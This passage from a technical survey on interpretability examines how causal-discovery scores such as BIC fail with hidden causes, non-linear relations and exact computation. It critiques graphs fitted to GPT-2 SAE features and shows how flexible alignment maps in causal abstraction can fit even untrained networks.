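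A rate of 0.9% is still high for a large search. Among 1,000 unrelated features, about 4,300 of the 499,500 pairs would pass the test at n = 1,000. Doubling the penalty to 2 ln n would cut this to about 100. Wienöbst and colleagues used the doubled penalty, which is standard in the field, and found that smaller penalties produced more false edges.

They tested FLOP, a search algorithm that restarts many times from altered versions of its best result. On simulated linear data with no hidden causes, FLOP with 100 restarts recovered the correct equivalence class in the following shares of runs.

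| True graph | Observations | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 50 nodes, about 200 edges | 1,000 | 60% |
| The same, with uniform instead of Gaussian noise | 1,000 | 54% |
| Alarm, a patient-monitoring network with 37 nodes | 1,000 | 82% |
| Random, 25 nodes, about 200 edges | 50,000 | 50% |
| Random, 25 nodes, about 200 edges | 1,000 | 0% |
| Scale-free (a few nodes have many links) | 1,000 | 10% |

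These are good results for a problem with so many possible graphs. Two older methods, PC and greedy equivalence search (GES), never recovered the 50-node graphs exactly. The remaining errors come partly from the score. On scale-free graphs, FLOP found a graph with a BIC at least as good as the true graph's in 94% of runs but recovered the true class in only 10%, so in most runs a wrong graph scored at least as well as the right one. On Pathfinder, a medical network with 109 nodes, extra restarts produced graphs that scored better but were further from the true graph.

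### When the common cause is missing

Now suppose the researcher records A and B but not X. An arrow between A and B improves the fit by 288 and adds a penalty of 6.9, so the search accepts it. A → B and B → A have the same score, and both are wrong as causal claims. The BIC penalty guards against patterns that arise by chance, but it doesn't exclude this arrow because A and B are statistically dependent.

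More data makes the problem worse. Solving the rule for r gives the smallest partial correlation that justifies an arrow:

$$r_c = \sqrt{1-n^{-1/n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}.$$

The correlation above which an arrow improves the BIC score is about 0.083 at n = 1,000 and 0.011 at n = 100,000. Suppose a weak hidden cause gives two units a correlation of 0.05. With 1,000 observations, an arrow between them improves the fit term by about 2.5, less than the penalty of 6.9, so it is left out. With 100,000, the improvement is about 250 and the penalty is 11.5, so the arrow is added. For the 10 million tokens that Balcells and colleagues used to compare SAE features, the threshold would be about 0.0013 if the tokens were independent observations. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the formula also overstates the evidence they provide.

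In *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova (2026) derived this threshold for hidden common causes and studied what happens to the rest of the graph. They used a Bayesian score that leads to the same rule in large samples, and turned the scores into a probability for every possible graph. An edge's probability is the total probability of the graphs that contain it.

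The simulations used five-variable networks, small enough to score every DAG, with 5,000 observations each. In half of the comparison, a hidden variable H added 0.8H to each of two variables that had no arrow between them. H and the noise had variance 1. Given their true parents, the two variables had a partial correlation of about 0.39, far above the threshold of 0.041. The table shows average edge probabilities for 20 networks of each kind, grouped by how the false edge changes the colliders around the affected pair.

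| Colliders around the pair | False edge, without H | False edge, with H | True edges, without H | True edges, with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, and the false edge can keep or add to them | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Present, and the false edge removes some | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Absent, but the false edge can create some | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Absent, and the false edge creates none | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

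Ghosh and colleagues call the result in the first and third rows silent failure, because the false edge has a high probability and the true edges look at least as certain as before. They call the other two rows noisy failure, because low probabilities for the true edges should warn the researcher. That warning is weak in the last row, where the true edges were just as uncertain without H. In both groups that started without colliders, the false edge was also more probable than the average true edge, so keeping only the most probable edges would not have removed it.

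Extending the A and B example shows how the search can give a false arrow a definite direction. Suppose another recorded variable, W, with variance 2, also drives A, so that A = X + U + W. With W already a parent of A, adding B → A gains 288 at n = 1,000, because the partial correlation between A and B given W is 0.5. Adding A → B gains only 134, because the variation W adds to A lowers the ordinary correlation between A and B to 0.35. The search therefore chooses W → A ← B. This collider correctly implies that W and B are independent, and no other graph is equivalent to it, so the search returns a definite arrow from B to A even though B has no effect on A.

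The experiments cover only one hidden cause of two variables in linear Gaussian data. But the one-arrow rule does not depend on where a partial correlation comes from, so a hidden cause that affects many components could justify a false arrow between any two of them. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using outside knowledge about which variables may share a cause, or testing the arrow by intervention.

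### Putting hidden causes in the graph

A researcher can also let the graph include hidden causes, but this does not help when A and B are the only measured variables. A hidden cause, an arrow from A to B, and an arrow from B to A can each explain the correlation with one parameter, so all three get the same score.

Recording more units can reveal the difference. Suppose X drives four units in the same way. Every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and a partial correlation of 0.25 given the other two units, so a graph without X needs all six possible edges. A graph with one hidden node needs only four. At n = 1,000, having two fewer edges lowers the penalty by 13.8, while chance alone would make the two extra edges improve the fit by only about 2. A dense cluster of edges can therefore be a sign that a common cause is missing.

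*Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (Ng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proved that a score can recover hidden structure up to equivalence under certain conditions, such as when every measured variable has exactly one hidden parent and every hidden variable has at least three measured children. Its model allows no arrows between measured variables, so it would rule out the toy network's real arrow from A to C in advance. *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) developed a greedy search with a similar guarantee for another class of models.

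Hidden variables also make a model's free parameters harder to count. If two hidden variables have the same parents and the same children, mixtures of the two can produce the same data, so one of the edges is redundant. In one example from Ng and colleagues, the edges and measured variables total 46, but the model has only 44 free parameters. They acknowledge the usual justification for BIC may not apply to such models, although it worked well in their simulations.

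The number of effective parameters can even depend on the parameters' values. In the model y = a tanh(bx) plus noise, b has no effect on y when a is zero, so it adds no real complexity. Statisticians call a model singular at such points. BIC still adds ln n for each parameter there, so its penalty is too large.

Zhou, Ng and Zhang (2026), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding*, tested this on a five-variable graph in which double-headed edges stand for hidden common causes. They compared the true graph with a copy that lacked one of these edges, averaging BIC over 30 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each. At an ordinary parameter setting, BIC was 16,224.5 for the true graph and 16,558.0 for the smaller one. At a singular setting, it was 16,029.3 for the true graph and 16,023.6 for the smaller one.

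Zhou and colleagues conclude that BIC discards the true graph at the singular setting. But they also prove that the two graphs produce exactly the same distribution there, so no amount of observational data could show that the extra edge exists. The graph BIC chooses is causally wrong but still describes the data. The score difference of 5.7 is about what we would expect from a redundant edge, which adds 6.9 to the penalty and improves the fit by about 1 by chance.

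Their alternative is the widely applicable BIC (WBIC), which averages the misfit over many parameter values and gives more weight to those that fit well. If a parameter has no effect on the data, varying it does not add to the misfit. In large samples,

$$\mathrm{WBIC} \approx -\ln L + \lambda \ln n,$$

where λ is half the number of parameters for an ordinary model and less for a singular one. At the singular setting, WBIC was 8,012.9 for the true graph and 8,013.9 for the smaller one, which is practically a tie. (WBIC values are about half as large as BIC values because of the factor of 2 in BIC.) The guarantee that WBIC finds the right graph assumes that the true graph has the smallest λ among all graphs that could have produced the data.

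Computing WBIC exactly is slow, so Zhou and colleagues used an approximation in their search. On random graphs, their method made fewer errors on average than an earlier BIC-based method: 2.8 against 4.7 with five variables, and 11.9 against 14.1 with eight. The two methods also search differently, so the score may not explain all of the improvement. Eight variables is very few compared with the thousands of features in one layer of a language model.

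### Non-linear relations and flexible fits

A linear score can lead to a false edge even when the common cause is in the data. Suppose A = X² + U and B = X² + V, with X, U and V as before. X has no linear correlation with A or B, because positive and negative values of X have the same effect, so the search misses both real edges. But A and B have a correlation of 2/3, so an arrow between them gains 588 at n = 1,000, and the search adds this false edge.

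Wienöbst and colleagues tested FLOP on non-linear data from graphs with 25 nodes and about 50 edges. They generated the relations with random neural networks in one experiment and with Gaussian processes, which produce random smooth curves, in another. FLOP found the best possible linear BIC in 44% of runs on the neural-network data and 72% on the Gaussian-process data. These percentages measure only how well FLOP searched. In both experiments, a good BIC did not mean few errors. The true graph had a worse BIC than the best-scoring graph, so a better search cannot fix this.

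The natural remedy is a more flexible model for each node, but then the penalty has to match the model. *CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose changes to a graph and accepts a change only if it improves BIC. It predicts each node, which takes a few discrete values, with a small neural network, but computes the penalty as if it had used a table of the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. For a two-valued node with three two-valued parents, the table has eight parameters. The neural network has 4,096 weights between its 64-number embedding and its 64 hidden units alone.

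They chose this penalty because counting the weights would make it far too severe. With 5,000 observations, 4,096 parameters would add about 35,000 to the BIC, whereas perfect predictions of a two-valued node could lower it by at most about 6,900. For discrete data, the chosen penalty is more likely to be too large than too small. A full table can represent any relation between a node and its parents, so the neural network cannot fit the data better than the table would, and the table doubles in size with every two-valued parent even if the real relation is simple. Imperfect training also introduces error, because BIC assumes that L is the highest likelihood the model can reach.

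Activations are continuous, so no finite table limits how closely a model can fit them. Suppose a researcher predicts one component from another with a flexible model that has 50 effective parameters, but penalises the edge by only ln n, as in the linear case. With 1,000 observations and no real relation, the model would improve the fit by about 50 on average, well above the penalty of 6.9. The search would then add false edges throughout the graph. Counting all 50 parameters would raise the penalty to 345 and keep most of these edges out.

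To check their score, Peng and colleagues started from the true Alarm graph and made 20 successive random changes in each of five runs. BIC and the number of errors had a correlation of about 0.85. This shows that random damage usually worsens the score, but a search selects for graphs that score well, including wrong ones. In their main results on Alarm, one version of the method could start from the graph produced by FCI, an older algorithm, and could return only graphs with an equal or better BIC. It found more of the true edges than FCI, but precision fell from 100% to 76.7% and the average number of errors rose from 30.0 to 31.2.

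### Exact computation inside a network

Score-based methods usually assume that each variable has some random noise of its own, but a neural network's activations have none. In the toy network, C is always 2A, so predicting C from A leaves no error. The term n ln s² then goes to minus infinity, and no finite penalty can offset it. Wienöbst and colleagues explicitly exclude variables with zero noise.

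Exact relations also violate faithfulness. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. X and Y are then interchangeable for predicting Z, like the two exact copies in the earlier circuit example. The PC algorithm deletes an edge if conditioning on other variables makes its two ends independent, so it removes both the X–Z and Y–Z edges and leaves Z with no cause. A score-based search would keep at least one of these edges, because dropping both worsens the fit. But if Y is a linear copy of X, the score does not determine which edge to keep.

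According to *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020), GES and similar greedy searches also rely on neighbouring nodes being detectably dependent, and relations like exclusive-or violate this assumption. Suppose a unit is active exactly when U and V agree, where U and V are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. Neither U nor V alone predicts the unit's activity, but together they determine it. With 1,000 observations and a probability table for each node, adding arrows from both U and V to the unit would improve the fit term by about 1,386 and increase the penalty by 20.7. Adding just one arrow would improve the fit term by about 1 and increase the penalty by 6.9, so a search that adds one arrow at a time would normally fail to reach the correct graph.

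Researchers record only some of a network's components, so unrecorded components and parts of the input usually leave some variation that a model can treat as noise. BIC assumes that the noise in different nodes is independent, but in a transformer the same unrecorded component can affect many nodes through the residual stream. Leaving components out therefore tends to create hidden common causes. Recording more components reduces that problem but brings the relations between them closer to exact, and BIC fails when relations are exact. Some methods can handle deterministic relations, for example by detecting and removing the variables that others fully determine. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews earlier methods of this kind, which assume that there are no hidden common causes.

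## Causal Concept Graphs: a graph fitted to GPT-2's features

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of features but doesn't show how they relate. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) tried to show this by fitting a directed graph to features of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They describe the edges as learned causal dependencies between concepts. On a test they designed, features chosen with the graph scored 5.65 and random features scored 1.03. But they never reran GPT-2 for this test, and most of the score follows from how they fitted the graph.

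### From prompts to a graph

The prompts came from three collections of reasoning questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated steps) and LogiQA (logical deduction). Meherab and colleagues took 300 examples from each collection and built a separate graph for each. For every prompt, they recorded the residual stream at layer 12 and averaged it over all positions to get one vector of 1,024 numbers. They wanted to trace reasoning step by step, but this averaging discards the order in which features become active.

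They then trained a TopK SAE with 256 features, which keeps the 13 largest activations for each prompt and sets the rest to zero. The average feature is therefore active on about 15 of the 300 prompts. The graph covers the 64 features that are active most often.

Let C be a table with one row per prompt and one column per feature, and let W_ij be the weight of the arrow from feature i to feature j. The method predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the others, CW, and chooses the weights that minimise

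$$\|C-CW\|^2+\lambda_1\|W\|_1+\lambda_2\,h(W),\qquad h(W)=\mathrm{tr}\!\left(e^{W\circ W}\right)-64.$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that removes weak edges. The third term penalises loops. W∘W contains the squares of the weights, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The matrix exponential sums the powers of this matrix, and the diagonal of the k-th power sums the products of squared weights along every route that returns to its start in k steps. So h is zero only when the graph has no loops. For two features joined by edges in opposite directions, with weights a and b, h is about a²b², which is zero if either weight is.

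Because h changes smoothly with the weights, an optimiser can adjust all 4,032 weights together, whereas the searches in the previous section tried one arrow at a time. Meherab and colleagues attribute this penalty to DAGMA (2022), but its exponential form comes from an earlier method, NOTEARS (2018). DAGMA uses the logarithm of a determinant instead.

The fitted graphs have 226 to 260 edges and may still contain loops. Meherab and colleagues treat the graphs' final h values, 0.0005 to 0.0006, as zero. But two features that point at each other with weights of 0.15 would produce an h of 0.0005, and the test counts any weight above 0.01 as an edge.

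### The Causal Fidelity Score

To measure the effect of feature i, Meherab and colleagues set its column in C to zero, recalculate CW, and add up the absolute changes in the predictions for each feature that i points to. The effect Δ_i is the average of these totals over the features in question. They compare 20 features that have many outgoing edges with 20 random ones:

$$\mathrm{CFS}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20}\min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{selected},s}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{random},s},\,0.001)},\;10\right).$$

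The Causal Fidelity Score (CFS) is an average ratio, with a minimum value for the denominator and a cap of 10 on each pair. The paper also calculates it for the features with the highest variance and for those with the highest activation. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

| Collection | Edges | Many outgoing edges | Highest variance | Highest activation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
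| ARC-Challenge | 226 | 5.73 | 3.49 | 2.55 | 1.03 |
| StrategyQA | 260 | 5.46 | 3.21 | 2.40 | 1.03 |
| LogiQA | 234 | 5.77 | 3.45 | 2.49 | 1.03 |

Meherab and colleagues conclude that the graph identifies features with large causal reach. But the calculation takes place entirely inside the fitted linear model. In the prediction for feature j, feature i appears only in the term W_ij times i's activation, and setting i to zero removes that term. Since the activations are never negative,

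$$\Delta_i = (\text{average weight of } i\text{'s outgoing edges}) \times (\text{sum of } i\text{'s activations}).$$

For example, a feature with total activation 60 and two outgoing edges of weights 0.2 and 0.4 has an effect of 0.3 × 60, or 18. Anyone with W and C could calculate this without a neural network. The weight of a false edge still counts in full.

Features without outgoing edges cause another problem, because their effect is zero by definition. When the random feature in a pair is one of these, the floor makes the denominator 0.001 and the ratio almost always reaches 10. Meherab and colleagues report that this happens often. Suppose half of the random features have no outgoing edges, and in the other pairs the selected and random features have equal effects. The score is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, even though the selected features are no stronger than other features with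 outgoing edges.

Meherab and colleagues call their score a conservative lower bound, because the floor and the cap both reduce ratios that would otherwise be larger or infinite. But a ratio of 10 against a feature with no outgoing edges is not evidence of a strong effect. They suggest a cleaner version that draws random features only from those with outgoing edges. This would leave out pairs that already score the maximum of 10, which could only lower the average.

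The random baseline does not fit this account. If half of the features had no outgoing edges, comparing random pairs of features would give 0 in half of the pairs, 10 in a quarter, and an ordinary ratio in the last quarter. The average would be about 2.75, not 1.03. A baseline near 1 would make sense if very few features lacked outgoing edges, but then few ratios would reach the cap for the stated reason. The baseline also has the same mean and standard deviation, 1.032 ± 0.034, in all three collections, which is surprising for three different graphs.

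Causal Concept Graphs used the same 300 prompts for fitting and evaluation. New prompts would not fix the score, because they would change only the sums of activations, not the weights. They would be more useful for checking whether CW still predicts the features.

### Seeds and ablations

Across 15 paired runs (five seeds on each of three collections), the graph's advantage over each alternative was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), which shows that the score is repeatable on these prompts. Meherab and colleagues also describe the graphs themselves as stable across seeds, but they don't report how many edges the graphs from different seeds share, and two graphs with no edges in common could have the same score.

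They also tested SAEs with 5, 13, 25 and 50 active features, and the score was highest with 13. It changed little for L1 penalties between 0.005 and 0.05, but a penalty of 0.1 left fewer than 50 edges and lowered the score towards that of the most active features. Removing the acyclicity penalty lowered the score to 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. The drop could also result from the scoring rule. Without the penalty, features can point at each other, so fewer may lack outgoing edges and fewer pairs would reach the cap.

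### Features in the same layer

When GPT-2 processes a prompt, each layer takes input only from earlier layers. Layer 12 can affect layer 13 at the same or later positions in the text, but it cannot affect layer 12 at any position. No feature in these graphs can therefore affect another during a run, so every arrow is false as a causal claim about the network. The features may still be statistically dependent, because the prompt and the earlier layers are hidden common causes.

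The SAE itself also creates dependence between features. Exactly 13 features are active on each prompt, so one can become active only if another drops out. If all 256 were otherwise interchangeable, each pair of on-off states would have a negligible correlation of −1/255. The conditional dependence is much stronger, because the states of any 255 features determine the state of the last one. This can affect the graph, which predicts each feature from the others. The graph includes only 64 of the features, which loosens the constraint by an amount that depends on how many of the 13 active features are usually among those 64.

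### Arrows that follow variance

Even when variables can drive each other, a method that minimises squared error may base the direction of an arrow on their variances rather than on which one drives the other. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that such methods tend to point arrows from low-variance variables to high-variance ones.

In the Gaussian toy network, X has variance 1 and A = X + U has variance 2. With the correct arrow, X → A, X has no parent, so its whole variance counts as error. The error left in A is 1, and the total is 2. With the arrow reversed, A contributes 2 and X contributes 0.5, for a total of 2.5, so least squares picks the correct direction. Multiplying every value of X by ten, as a change of units might, raises the totals to 100 + 1 = 101 for the correct arrow and 2 + 50 = 52 for the reversed one, so least squares picks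 the wrong direction. BIC gives the two directions the same score in both cases.

This matters for the reputation of continuous methods because researchers had mostly tested them on simulated data. In a typical simulation, each variable receives the variance of its causes plus some added noise, so variance grows along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues measured this with varsortability, the share of directed paths whose last variable has higher variance than the first. It averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations. A simple baseline that sorted the variables by variance and then ran sparse regressions matched the best continuous methods. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM, recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class.

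Meherab and colleagues minimise a formula with the same squared-error term. The formula does not subtract averages, so for a pair of features the error is smaller when the arrow points to the one with the larger mean squared activation. The L1 penalty works against this, because an arrow from a weak feature to a strong one needs a larger weight, and the net effect depends on the data. The scale of an SAE feature is also partly arbitrary. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged but could reverse an arrow in the graph.

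Meherab and colleagues suggest that the most active features scored poorly because they are downstream of the true drivers. Least squares could point arrows toward strongly active features even if no such drivers existed. Refitting the graph after rescaling all 64 features to the same variance would show how many arrows depend on scale.

### What rerunning GPT-2 would add

Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their model is linear, that they studied only one layer of one network, and that their baselines are simplified. They call the ranking by variance "ROME-style", after a method for locating and editing facts, but the original method reruns the network on corrupted inputs. They advise readers to treat the graphs as partial evidence, not a complete explanation. Their method needs no human-made list of concepts, and its graphs could still be useful as summaries of which features occur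 together.

A real intervention would remove one feature's contribution from the residual stream at layer 12 and run the remaining layers. The other 63 features in the graph would stay the same, because GPT-2 has already computed them. Researchers would instead measure the effect on the features of later layers, as in the ablations by Balcells and colleagues, or on the probability that GPT-2 gives to an answer. They could then compare features that have many edges with equally active features that have few. If removing either kind affected GPT-2 equally, the number of edges would not indicate causal importance. This experiment would also need an SAE trained on individual positions, because an SAE trained on averages does not determine how to change each position.

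### Ising graphs without arrows

Another option is to claim only conditional dependence and leave out the arrows. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, did this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They recorded only whether each SAE feature was active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) and fitted

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

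Here h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if two features are active together more than the other features would explain, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent given all the others. To limit false edges, Bhalla and colleagues set the strength of the penalty on couplings with an extended version of BIC, which penalises each edge more heavily when there are more candidate edges.

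They wanted to find groups of features that together represent one continuous concept, such as the day of the week, which SAEs often split among many features. On nine features from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly. A simple measure of conditional co-activation did about as well, while Pearson correlation and decoder vector similarity failed. The full procedure also found a group of features related to uncertainty in scientific measurements, which they had not looked for. They warn that these groups are unreliable when features respond to a mixture of values.

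Bhalla and colleagues describe the couplings as direct interactions, a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. All the features come from one layer, and a cause missing from the model can still produce a coupling.

The result about zero couplings also assumes that every combination of active and inactive features is possible, which TopK rules out. If exactly k of n features are active, the sum of s_i s_j over all pairs is always the same, so adding a constant to every coupling leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A coupling of zero therefore has no fixed meaning. The search for groups in Llama used an SAE that fixes only the average number of active features over a batch. The number can vary between inputs, so this exact problem does not arise.

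### Graphs from rewritten inputs

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) did rerun their models, but the nodes of their graphs are concepts, such as headache or sensitivity to light, rather than model components. The language model itself identifies these concepts in a text and indicates which possible answers each one supports.

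To collect data, the researchers had the model rewrite each text in a chain of steps. Each rewrite was meant to strengthen or weaken the link between one concept and one answer, for example by deleting a patient's remark that light makes the headache worse. The model then labelled the new text. The researchers kept a rewrite only if the target changed as intended and no more than one or two other concepts changed. They then ran the labelled texts through a causal discovery algorithm that allows loops.

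They tested Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on diagnosis, sentiment and choosing the better of two responses. In every comparison, a node's parents in the graph predicted it more accurately than other sets of concepts did on average. For Gemini's diagnoses, accuracy was 67% with the parents and averaged 61% with the other sets. That average includes very small sets, so it is easy to beat. The parents' rank among the sets is more informative. For predicting the model's answer, the parents were among the three best sets in 50% to 100% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance.

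Good prediction does not establish the direction of an edge between two concepts. The rule for keeping rewrites could also hide important causes, because if changing one concept always changes four others, every rewrite that changes it will be discarded. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the same model writes, labels and judges the texts, so its errors can carry through the whole procedure. Their graphs mainly provide evidence about how a model's descriptions and answers vary with the text, and do not identify which internal parts are responsible.

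### Relations across tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, kept the order of the text that Meherab and colleagues averaged away. In their model, the activations at token t are a linear mixture of concepts, x_t = Az_t, and the concepts follow

$$z_t=\sum_{\tau>0}B_\tau z_{t-\tau}+Mz_t+\epsilon_t.$$

B_τ holds the effects of concepts τ tokens earlier, M holds relations between concepts at the same token, and ε_t is noise. The concepts and relations were learned together, with L1 penalties on B_τ and M.

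Song and colleagues' main contribution is a set of conditions for identifiability, meaning that only one solution fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the concepts. The noise must be independent across concepts and over time, and at most one noise component may be Gaussian. The process must be stable, and the matrix of effects at the longest delay must have full rank. There can be no more concepts than dimensions in the activations. Even then, the concepts can remain mixed together unless M is also sparse in a particular way. The preprint relied on an existing theorem for more general processes. In the conference version, they show that one of that theorem's assumptions cannot hold in a linear model, and they give a new proof.

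On artificial data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. The guarantee does not cover the main results on Pythia-160M, where the activations have 768 dimensions but the examples use 3,072 concepts.

One of those examples links "appeals" to a later "affirmed" in American court documents. The coefficient for this kind of relation was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all coefficients, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. Part of this gap may come from the L1 penalty, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so shrinks the standard deviation.

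Token order gives these arrows a direction, but it does not make them causal inside Pythia, because the features again come from one layer. Court documents would produce this pattern in any features that respond to "appeals" and "affirmed". To learn whether Pythia uses the "appeals" feature when it predicts "affirmed", a researcher would have to remove the feature at the earlier token and rerun the later layers.

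## Flexible alignment maps that fit untrained networks

Meherab and colleagues scored their graphs without rerunning GPT-2, so the scores could not show what GPT-2 does. Causal abstraction is stricter because it reruns the network. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain a network's behaviour, matches the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations, and then changes those parts. If the network responds as the algorithm would, the researcher concludes that it implements the algorithm. But if the matching method is flexible enough, even an untrained network can pass this test.

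### Matching a network to an algorithm

A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four vectors, x₁ to x₄, of four numbers each, and the correct output is

$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big).$$

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task first computes L (whether x₁ equals x₂) and R (whether x₃ equals x₄), then checks whether L equals R.

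Suppose both pairs match in one input, called the base, so L, R and the output are all true. In a second input, called the source, L is false. If we run the algorithm on the base but give L its value from the source, the output becomes false. A network that implements this algorithm should encode L somewhere in its activations, and replacing that part of the activations with its value from the source should also make the network's output false.

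L need not have neurons of its own. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites an activation vector h as another vector of the same length, and reserve some entries of the new vector for L. To perform an interchange intervention, they rewrite the activations from both inputs, copy the reserved entries from the source into the base, and convert the result back:

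$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{source}})_L,\ \varphi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The network's remaining layers then run on h′.

Geiger and colleagues developed the standard way to find φ, distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses a layer and the number of entries for each variable, draws many pairs of inputs, and uses the algorithm to calculate the right answer after each swap. Training adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, so that the network gives these answers. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on new pairs after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced true-or-false task.

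DAS training rewards φ for producing the answers that the hypothesis predicts, just as training rewards a probe for producing the labels.

### Why a suitable map exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists for every algorithm. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts and digital images.
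2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector from which the remaining layers produce that answer without a tie. This vector need not come from a real input.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

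Pimentel, who also co-wrote the new theorem paper, made the second assumption with colleagues in a 2020 proof about BERT. Sutter and colleagues prove that this assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in a language model that can never rank some tokens first, but they cite evidence that this is rare. The fifth limits "any algorithm" to those that give the same answers as the network, so the candidates differ only in how they reach those answers.

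The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table, giving each real activation vector a code in which every entry alone identifies the input. There are enough codes because there are more real numbers than items in any list. Suppose the base is input 17, with code (17, 17), and the source is input 42, with code (42, 42). If the first entry is reserved for L, the swap produces (42, 17).

No real input has the code (42, 17), so the map can convert it into any unused activation vector. The code also identifies both inputs, which together determine the algorithm's answer. The map therefore converts the code into a vector that leads to that answer. By the third assumption, at least one such vector exists and small changes to it leave the answer unchanged, so every mixed code can have its own vector.

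The same construction works for other algorithms. Suppose x₁ and x₂ differ in input 17 but match in input 42, and x₃ equals x₄ in input 17. With the first algorithm, the swap makes L true, so the answer should be true. Another algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested stores x₁ itself. Copying x₁ from input 42 into input 17 would almost certainly leave it different from x₂, so the answer should be false. The map converts (42, 17) into a vector that leads to "true" when fitting the first algorithm and a vector that leads to "false" when fitting the second. The same network can fit both algorithms, as long as it keeps its inputs distinct and can produce each answer.

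### Maps fitted to trained and untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations as they are and searches for suitable neurons. The linear map, used in the original DAS experiments, rotates or reflects the activation space, so a variable can occupy any set of perpendicular directions. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network. In the standard design, each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

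$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a'),$$

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(a′) and then F(b) recovers the original halves. Adding layers or hidden units makes the map more flexible.

After training, a network with three hidden layers of 16 units reached over 99% accuracy on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that uses L and R was much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, which a researcher could take as evidence of where the network keeps the two variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer provided this evidence.

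The most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network in the best of five runs. The best run is the right one for showing that training can find such a map, but it provides little evidence of how often training would succeed.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models on indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. They used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and intervened at the middle layer.

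Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect for untrained models of all four sizes. Sutter and colleagues could also align the fully trained 31M and 70M models, though less accurately than the untrained versions. They suggest that late in training, the activations of these small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

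A model can fail the task and still give the right answers after a swap. In an ordinary run, φ and its inverse cancel out, so the map cannot correct the model's mistakes. After a swap they no longer cancel, and the map can convert the mixed code into activations that lead to the right answer. IIA counts only runs with a swap, but the theorem also covers ordinary runs, so it must assume that the network solves the task. The results for untrained models therefore come from experiments.

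Training reduced how flexible the map had to be. The 410M model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the linear map came close only for the fully trained model. The map complexity needed to reach the best IIA therefore distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, whereas the best IIA alone does not. Description length and accuracy–complexity curves use the same kind of information for probes.

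A low score is also hard to interpret. Sutter and colleagues tested five other versions of the 410M model, trained from different random seeds. One learned the task, but they could not align it even with a non-linear map. They attribute this failure to the map's training, which they had not tuned extensively. In their experiments, IIA often stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly, so stopping the training too early would miss an alignment.

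### Where the non-linear map fails

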